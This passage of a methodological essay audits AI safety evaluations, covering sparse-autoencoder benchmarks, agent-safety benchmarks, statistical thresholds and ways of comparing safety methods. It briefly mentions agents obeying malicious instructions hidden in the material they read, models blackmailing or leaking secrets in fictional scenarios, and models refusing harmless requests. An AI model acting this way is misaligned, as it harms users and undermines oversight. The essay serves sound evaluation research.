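*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) introduced both tests to measure whether an SAE keeps different concepts in different latents.

SCR automates the case that Marks described, in which a classifier for professions relies on gender because every professor in its training biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. The test finds the $N$ latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero, and measures how well the classifier then identifies professions in a balanced set of biographies. The score is

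$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the deletion, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. With invented accuracies of 65%, 80% and 95%, the score is 0.5. If the deleted latents also carried information about professions, accuracy rises less, and the score can even be negative.

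TPP doesn't need biased data. The researcher trains a classifier for each of several professions, then deletes the $N$ latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is the average fall in accuracy for the targeted profession minus the average fall for the others. If deleting the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 points and that of the other classifiers by 4 points, the score for dentists is 0.16.

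Researchers have to choose $N$. SAEBench's main results use 20, while Chanin treats 10 as the usual setting and also tests values up to 500.

### Repeated runs on one SAE

Chanin ran each test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the five scores is noise in the test. Let $s$ be their standard deviation. If a researcher tests two equally good SAEs once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, the 95% threshold uses the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose critical value is 2.776. The minimum reliable difference is therefore

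$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

The sae-probes test, a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, has a standard deviation of 0.002 with five latents, so the minimum reliable difference is 0.008. If one SAE scores 0.800, a researcher can't conclude that another is better if it scores 0.805, but can if it scores 0.810.

The table gives the results for seven scores. The thresholds for SCR and TPP with 20 latents come from applying the formula to Chanin's standard deviations.

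| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |

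For TPP with 20 latents, the smallest difference that a single run can detect is larger than the score itself, so a rival SAE would have to more than double the score before one run could show that it was better. SCR is much less noisy. Matryoshka SAEs had a 30% lead on SCR, which would be about 0.08 on a score of 0.263, so noise in the test probably doesn't explain their lead.

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about $2.3\,s$ with three runs and $1.5\,s$ with five, according to Chanin's formula. (The paper's text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.) The threshold still accounts only for noise in the test. Two SAEs of the same design also differ if they were trained from different seeds, so comparing designs requires a larger gap.

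### Synthetic data with known features

A test can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies (such as pigs under mammals), and trained 35 SAEs on them. The SAEs had 4,096 latents each and covered five designs and seven sparsity levels. The main measure of true quality pairs each latent's direction with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between each test and this measure.

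| Latents deleted | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.60 |

TPP had almost no correlation with true quality at its usual setting. The correlation was higher (0.42) for features so rare that a dictionary of this size wouldn't be expected to learn them, though a sound test should show no correlation there. TPP also had a correlation of −0.69 with a second measure of quality, based on whether latents activate when their features are present.

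Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose latents were the true features. With 10 latents deleted, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR otherwise looks respectable at that setting. One plausible reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept in this test, so deleting 10 also removes at least eight others that the classifier might need. Deleting 500 removes an eighth of the dictionary. An SAE that spread the concept over many latents would lose less of what the classifier needs.

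That explanation also suggests that the synthetic test may be too harsh. In a real language model, gender may involve separate latents for pronouns, first names and family roles, and deleting 20 might be about right. When Karvonen and Rager's group introduced the tests, they said nobody knew how many latents a good SAE should have for a concept. But even within the synthetic setting, SCR's correlation with true quality varied widely, at 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10 on three variants of the data. These figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs, but a researcher with a real model wouldn't know which of them applied.

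Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when Chanin used 16 latents and features within the SAE's capacity. But it can't separate good SAEs from very good ones, because nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Scores during training

For the third check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B and tested them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP both fell for all four SAEs as training went on. With 10 deleted, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

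The researchers who introduced the tests ran a similar check in 2024 and found that both scores rose on average. The two findings are compatible because the earlier SAEs, which were trained on only about 200 million tokens, gained 85% of their SCR score in the first 20 million, while Chanin measured the trend after the first 100 million.

Chanin regards a score that falls during training as a clear sign of a bad test, since it implies that training makes the SAE worse. Training probably doesn't make SAEs worse at everything, but it could make them worse at separating concepts.

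At the setting of 10 latents, SCR fell only for the BatchTopK SAEs, which have no protection against feature absorption. Absorption may explain the drop, since ordinary training rewards it a little at every step. The audit didn't measure absorption, so it can't rule this out. The synthetic results are stronger evidence against SCR and TPP because the true features are known in those tests.

### What remains of the case for Matryoshka SAEs

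The published case that Matryoshka SAEs are better than their curve suggests rested partly on SCR and TPP. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) reported that the design clearly beat six others on both tests, and took this as evidence that it separates concepts better. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later listed removal of concepts and spurious correlations among the strengths of the design it builds on. Bussmann and colleagues' results and those in SAEBench are not independent either, since both compare Matryoshka SAEs with the same set of baseline SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B.

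The next table shows how the five measures that favoured Matryoshka fared in the audit.

| Measure | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| SCR | Failed |
| TPP | Failed |
| RAVEL | Very little noise, and rose during training; no check against known features |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Tracked known features, but noisier than researchers had assumed |
| Absorption | Not audited |

RAVEL's overall score is the average of two parts, which measure whether an edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves other facts alone. Each part is noisy, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their errors almost cancel in the average. Chanin could not check RAVEL on synthetic data because the test requires a real language model to edit.

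Chanin didn't audit the absorption test because it diagnoses one fault and doesn't measure general quality. Chanin also didn't audit the test for removing dangerous knowledge, which is the closest in SAEBench to a safety task, because it needs chat models and the other tests use base models.

The absorption result is still hard to dismiss. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs, while Matryoshka explained 70% of the variance and BatchTopK 72%. So a slightly worse curve can go with much less absorption. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE absorbed general features into specific ones, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost exactly. The broader claim that Matryoshka SAEs are better at separating concepts in general now depends mostly on RAVEL.

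Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the six audited tests, but results on its datasets provide little support for that claim. When Kantamneni and colleagues used those datasets to compare SAE designs, the newer designs had no statistically significant advantage.

A test that did well in the audit can still be unsuitable for some purposes. In another experiment, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. This SAE would be useless for steering. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability still gave it almost exactly the same scores as the intact SAE, because they depend only on when latents activate. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and the SCR score fell from 0.21 to about zero. SCR can therefore detect a badly broken SAE, even though it is unreliable for judging which of two working SAEs is better.

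### Agreement between tests

Chanin also compared how different tests ranked the same SAEs. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 among the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, which differed greatly, but 0.08 among four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single training setting. The correlation between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten was −0.4.

Each correlation is crude because it rests on only four SAEs, but the averages cover 30 scores in the first group and 17 in the second. Noise alone would produce the low figure if the four SAEs were nearly equal in quality, so it doesn't prove that the tests measure different things. Chanin has evidence that noise was a large part of the problem. Chanin trained each of the four similar versions from three seeds and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the version and how much from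 seeds and checkpoints. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the versions: four measures of reconstruction and related properties, sae-probes with one and five latents, and RAVEL.

Reconstruction error separates SAEs more clearly than most downstream tests do, which helps explain why researchers kept using the curve. Among the very different SAEs, reconstruction error varied 14 times as much between SAEs as between checkpoints. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Someone making a small change to an SAE can see its effect on reconstruction error at once, while most downstream tests would need many more runs to detect any effect. A small disagreement between the curve and one of these tests is therefore weak evidence against the curve.

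### Benchmarks for agent safety

Tests of whole models have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

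R-Judge's headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a share $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, which gives 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702.

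The choice of score also affects whether R-Judge seems to measure safety or general capability. Across 20 models, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The share of safe records that a model labeled safe, computed from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

AgentHarm can favour weak models, because a model that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score. It was also the worst at recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge, where it labelled only 4% of the safe records as safe. The benchmarks test different things, so their rankings can differ without making any of them invalid, but a developer can't substitute one for another.

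Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those that did better on AgentHarm were worse at recognising safe records (a correlation of −0.64), which looked like a tradeoff. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a study of seven models could easily report a tradeoff that isn't there.

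In one more encouraging comparison, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test of 19 models, after adjusting for scores on two knowledge exams. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, the result supports using AgentHarm to predict closely related behaviour. AgentHarm scores had no clear relationship with whether models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios.

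### Agreement with experts

Researchers often validate an automated test by checking that it agrees with human experts, but expert opinion can be a proxy too. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of American fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. These ratings are meant to reflect how much pupils learn, and the data also included an estimate of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, compared with what their earlier results predicted.

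Models that agreed more with the experts were not correspondingly better at identifying the classes that learned more, and in many cases their ratings had a more negative relationship with learning. The models also agreed with one another more than with the experts, which suggests that they made similar mistakes in judging teaching. Combining models by counting only the lessons on which three agreed, or by giving more weight to those that knew more about teaching, often made the relationship with learning worse. Similarly, GPT-4.1 tended to approve the fake refusals described earlier, as the gold judge did, so a second judge's approval added little evidence.

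The estimates of learning are noisy and describe a teacher's whole year, while each model read part of one lesson, so even a perfect judge of that lesson might predict them only weakly. The results also cover only one school subject in four American districts. Hardy and Kim repeated the analysis, adjusting for several confounding factors, and reached the same conclusions. But the study can't show how often agreement with experts fails to predict the final outcome in tests of AI safety, where researchers rarely have any measure of that outcome.

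## How should a comparison of safety methods be designed?

Tradeoff curves and downstream tests can both give the wrong answer, so a researcher has to plan a comparison before running it, starting with the target. For a customer-service chatbot, the target might be to minimise harmful answers under attack while refusing at most 2% of ordinary requests. Writing this down first stops researchers from later choosing whichever test their own method happened to win. If they run eight independent tests on two equally good methods, the chance that at least one test shows a difference at the 5% significance level is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%.

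Averaging the eight results doesn't solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging SAEBench's measures into one score, because different users need different things from an SAE and any weighting would be arbitrary.

### Equal tuning over the same range

Every method should cover the same range on the horizontal axis. Using the same settings doesn't guarantee this, because a KL penalty weight of 0.1 might leave one method at 3 nats of KL divergence and another at 12. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) therefore used the same target KL divergence for every method instead of the same penalty weight.

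Each method also needs the same tuning effort. On introductory programming problems, better settings raised PPO from well below iterated DPO to well above it. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a protocol that safety researchers could copy. Each training algorithm got the same number of trial runs on a given dataset (50 or 100), over nearly the same ranges of common settings such as the learning rate. The trial runs used a fifth of the full training budget and served only to choose settings. The researchers then trained each algorithm in full with its best settings, using three random seeds, and reported the final results rather than the best results reached during training.

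Identical settings can favor one candidate over another, so they don't guarantee equal tuning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small language model on two versions of a text dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version gave better results at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. A researcher who used the same rate for both to be fair could have reached either conclusion, depending on the rate chosen.

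### Baselines, repeats and the range of use

The plot should include the untreated model, to show how much each defence reduces usefulness. It should also include the simplest strong alternative. On Llama 3.1 8B, a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly made the model both safer and more useful than an elaborate SAE-based defence did.

Researchers should retrain each method from several seeds and show an interval around each difference. They also need enough test requests. Suppose one defence lets through 10% of harmful requests and another lets through 8%. If each faces 200 requests, the 95% interval around the 2-point difference extends 5.6 points either side. Narrowing it to 2 points either side takes about 1,600 requests per defence. Testing both defences on the same requests usually narrows the interval, because hard requests tend to be hard for both. Noise in the test adds further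 uncertainty, as Chanin's minimum reliable differences show.

A method's advantage on a tradeoff curve matters only in the range where the developer will use the method. For SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs at several sparsity levels between an L0 of 20 and 200. The rest of the test set-up should also match the intended use. The method in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* prepares a model for best-of-4 sampling. With best-of-4 sampling, the method had a better curve of helpfulness against harmlessness than standard training, but it had no advantage without that sampling. A developer who plans to show users the model's first response should therefore ignore the best-of-4 result.

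### Area and hypervolume

Many researchers reduce each curve to a single number, such as the area under it. Take the invented methods A and B from the first section, whose curves crossed (at 5 and 20 nats, A earned rewards of 4 and 5, and B earned 3 and 7), and join each method's two points with a straight line. If the plot runs from 5 nats to $K$ nats, A's area minus B's is

$$\int_5^K \big[F_A(k) - F_B(k)\big]\,dk = (K-5) - \frac{(K-5)^2}{10}$$

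This is positive when $K$ is below 15 and negative when $K$ is above 15. A researcher who stops the plot at 12 nats will conclude that A is better, and one who continues to 20 nats will choose B.

Hypervolume is the area between a method's points and a reference point that is worse than all of them (a volume when there are three or more measures). According to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), it reflects both how close the points come to the best attainable curve and how well they spread along it. But the choice of reference point can change which method scores higher. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) gives an example in which two methods score 44 and 40 with one reference point, and 48 and 49 with another.

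Sometimes the reference point depends on which other methods are in the comparison. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) sets it, on each measure, at the worst score of any method minus a tenth of the range. The table applies that rule to two invented methods. P scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for usefulness, and Q scores 0.6 and 0.8.

| Third method in the comparison | Reference point (safety, usefulness) | Hypervolume of P | Hypervolume of Q |
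|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57, 0.47 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Unsafe (0.1, 0.5) | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.026 | 0.191 |
| Unhelpful (0.6, 0.1) | 0.57, 0.03 | 0.155 | 0.023 |

P and Q tie when compared alone. Adding an unsafe method to the comparison makes Q the clear winner, and adding an unhelpful one does the same for P, even though nobody would use either added method.

A fixed reference point avoids this. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1 and sets the reference point at zero on each. A developer could instead set it at the lowest safety and usefulness they would accept. Methods that fall short of the reference point then score zero. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) treats this as a drawback because it can leave only the best algorithm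 with a nonzero score, but zero seems right for an unacceptable method when the goal is to choose one to deploy.

If method A's curve is at least as good as method B's everywhere, A's area and hypervolume are also at least as large, whatever range or reference point is used. These summaries can therefore help choose between the methods only when their curves cross, and in that case the developer's own needs are a better guide.

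### Choosing on one dataset and scoring on another

A researcher who tries 20 equally good versions of a method and reports the best score will overstate the method's true score by about 1.9 standard errors on average. This bias, called the winner's curse, can change which of two systems looks better, so *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) judges ways of reporting a tuned system's score partly by whether they correctly show which system is better.

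The same error can favour the baseline. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied safety routers, which read each request and choose which of several models answers it. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model. If they pick that model by its results on the test requests, they use information no developer would have in advance.

Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect on HELM Safety, using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. They held out whole categories of request for testing, to imitate a deployed system receiving new kinds of request. The table shows the average percentage of test requests that produced a harmful answer.

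| Models available | Single model chosen on test requests | Single model chosen on training requests | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 13.9 |
| 44 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 8.2 |

With five models available, the router looked 7 points worse than the best single model if the researcher chose that model with hindsight, but 2 points better if the researcher chose without hindsight. With 44 models, there was always one that happened to give no harmful answers in the test categories, so no router could have beaten it.

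The error depended on how the test requests differed from the training requests. Across pool sizes, it ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 points when Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, and from 4.5 to 11.3 points when they held out whole categories. The error met their preregistered statistical test in only three of seven safety datasets. For the 44-model pool, it fell from 11.3 points to 1.2 when they counted only the harm found by one of the two judges.

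The fair comparison doesn't strongly support routers either. The median difference between the router and the fairly chosen model was zero, because the router usually sent every request to one model.

The model with the lowest harm in the pool of 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Someone who selected on harm alone would therefore have picked an unusually cautious model without noticing. Replacing one published judge with the other changed which model was rated safest. On refusals of harmless requests, the two judges' top five models had only one in common. A judge used to select a method should therefore not be the only one used to score it.

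### Treating requirements as a sample

Testing a method on held-out categories or attacks shows how it performs on them. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) asks what such a test implies about untested requirements. It describes each requirement by a measure of loss, a source of examples and the highest acceptable average loss. For example, a chatbot might be required to answer no more than 1% of requests for help with poisons.

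Their guarantee holds only if the test requirements are independent random draws from a fixed population of requirements and the model is final before anyone draws them.

Suppose that losses run from 0 to 1 and that a tester wants to catch any model that breaks more than a share $\epsilon$ of all requirements by a margin greater than $\gamma$. The tester draws $n$ requirements, tries $k$ fresh examples of each, and accepts the model only if it passes every one. The chance of accepting a bad model is at most $\delta$ if

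$$k = \left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil, \qquad n = \left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right\rceil$$

With this many examples, the tester has at least an even chance of noticing a badly broken requirement. Each random draw therefore exposes a bad model with probability at least $\epsilon/2$, and the chance that all $n$ draws miss is at most $e^{-n\epsilon/2}$, which is no more than $\delta$. For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the tester needs 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total.

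Safety researchers rarely test on anywhere near 120 independent requirements. CHASE, the defence that trains against an attacker model, was tested against five unfamiliar families of attack. Even if a defence stopped five randomly chosen families, the result would be weak evidence, because a defence that fails against 45% of all attack families would still have a 5% chance of doing so.

Estimating how large a problem is takes more data than deciding whether a model passes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a gap between how badly a model violates its training requirements and how badly it violates requirements in general. Their simplest method needs 3,506 fresh requirements to estimate that gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. They proved that the number of requirements must grow with $1/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case, where $\epsilon$ is now the permitted error.

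The sampling assumption is hard to satisfy. Published attacks often build on one another, so a set of them may contain many near-duplicates and still leave important requirements untested. An AI system could generate new requirements, but it might miss the same ones that the model under test misses. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and if a defence fails against 5% of attack families, a persistent attacker will look for those families.

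### Testing whether a curve predicts the target

Once several methods have results on both the plot and the target, a researcher can check whether one predicts the other. The researcher ranks the methods on the curve, at the level where developers will use them, and again on the target. If $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, Spearman's rank correlation is

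$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For seven methods, it equals $1 - \sum d^2/56$, where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. The table uses the real order of SAEBench's seven designs on the sparsity-fidelity curve, at an L0 below 100. The target ranking is invented, and it puts Matryoshka first and keeps the other six in the same order.

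| Design | Rank on curve | Rank on target | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| TopK | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| JumpReLU | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gated | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Matryoshka | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| P-annealing | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ReLU | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so $\rho$ is 0.64. With seven designs, $\rho$ must reach 0.786 to be significant at the 5% level, according to a table from the University of Washington. Any other order of the remaining six designs would lower $\rho$, so these seven designs could not have shown a significant positive link between the curve and any test that Matryoshka won.

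They couldn't have ruled out a strong link either. An approximate 95% interval around 0.64 runs from −0.2 to 0.9.

With five methods, the rankings on the proxy and the target must match perfectly for their correlation to be statistically significant at the two-sided 5% level. The threshold falls to a correlation of 0.648 for ten methods and 0.450 for 20, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. If the true correlation is 0.6, a study of seven methods has only about a one-in-four chance of a significant result, compared with about four in five for a study of 20. Many comparisons of safety methods cover fewer than ten, which is usually too few to show that a curve predicts the target.

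Some studies of reward models include enough models to test whether a benchmark predicts policy performance. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes 17 reward models, each used to train a policy. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy performance, while accuracy on the paper's new benchmark explained more than 60%. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. These correlations are higher than those for rival benchmarks, but neither would be statistically significant even with 20 models.

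The result also depends on which methods the researcher includes. Adding a few very poor ones can produce a high correlation that doesn't help anyone choose among the good ones. Among the eight strong reward models that suited the policy Malik and colleagues were training, the rank correlation between benchmark score and PPO result works out to about −0.28. However, the PPO results differed by only 1.2 points, so their order may be mostly noise.

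Different settings of one method don't count as separate methods. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs to compare interpretability with steering, but these covered only five designs. Kendall's $\tau$ between interpretability and steering ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 within four of the designs, but was −0.20 within Gated SAEs.

Researchers should also measure the proxy and the target on separate samples where they can, because an unusually easy batch of prompts can raise both scores. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) reports that this shared error can still help in choosing among proxies. Ranking 63 candidate proxies by shared error gave an order that correlated with the one from comparing separate halves of the data ($\rho$ = 0.65). This supports using shared error to shortlist proxies, but not to measure how well a proxy predicts the target.

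### Using curves for screening

Running the full tests on every method may be impractical. Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to take one to two hours per SAE, so testing 200 SAEs once could take 400 hours, and the noisier tests need several runs. Reconstruction error is quick to compute and separates similar SAEs more clearly than most downstream tests do. Using a tradeoff curve to choose which methods get the full tests is therefore reasonable, provided that this seldom eliminates the method that would have done best on them.

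A researcher can measure the loss from shortlisting by testing every method on the target, then subtracting the best result among the top $k$ methods on the curve from the best result overall. In SAEBench, shortlisting the top three designs on the curve would have eliminated Matryoshka. Shortlisting five would have kept it, but would have meant testing nearly every design. Dropping only ReLU would have been safe on most measures at the usual sparsity levels.

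Measurements that take little compute have worked well for screening in other parts of machine learning. Wang, Wu and their co-authors used small models to rank 23 training datasets for a larger model. The small models' ranking was unreliable at a standard learning rate, but at a much lower rate its correlation with the ranking from fully tuned larger models rose above 0.95. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a search for the best three of 80 low-compute measures. The chosen three had a rank correlation of 0.88 with benchmark results when the researchers picked them knowing the target task's answers, and 0.78 when they picked them without those answers. A developer can expect a correlation closer to 0.78 on a new task.

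Both studies predicted general capability, and the study of datasets used the same kind of prediction loss for the small and large models. Predicting safety from reward or sparsity extrapolates further. To justify it, researchers would need results for perhaps 20 methods from several families, on the kind of task the developer cares about, with the screening rule fixed in advance. They should also occasionally run the full tests on a few rejected methods, chosen at random. Otherwise they could not tell if screening with the curve had begun to reject good methods, which could happen as developers tune new methods to do well on it.
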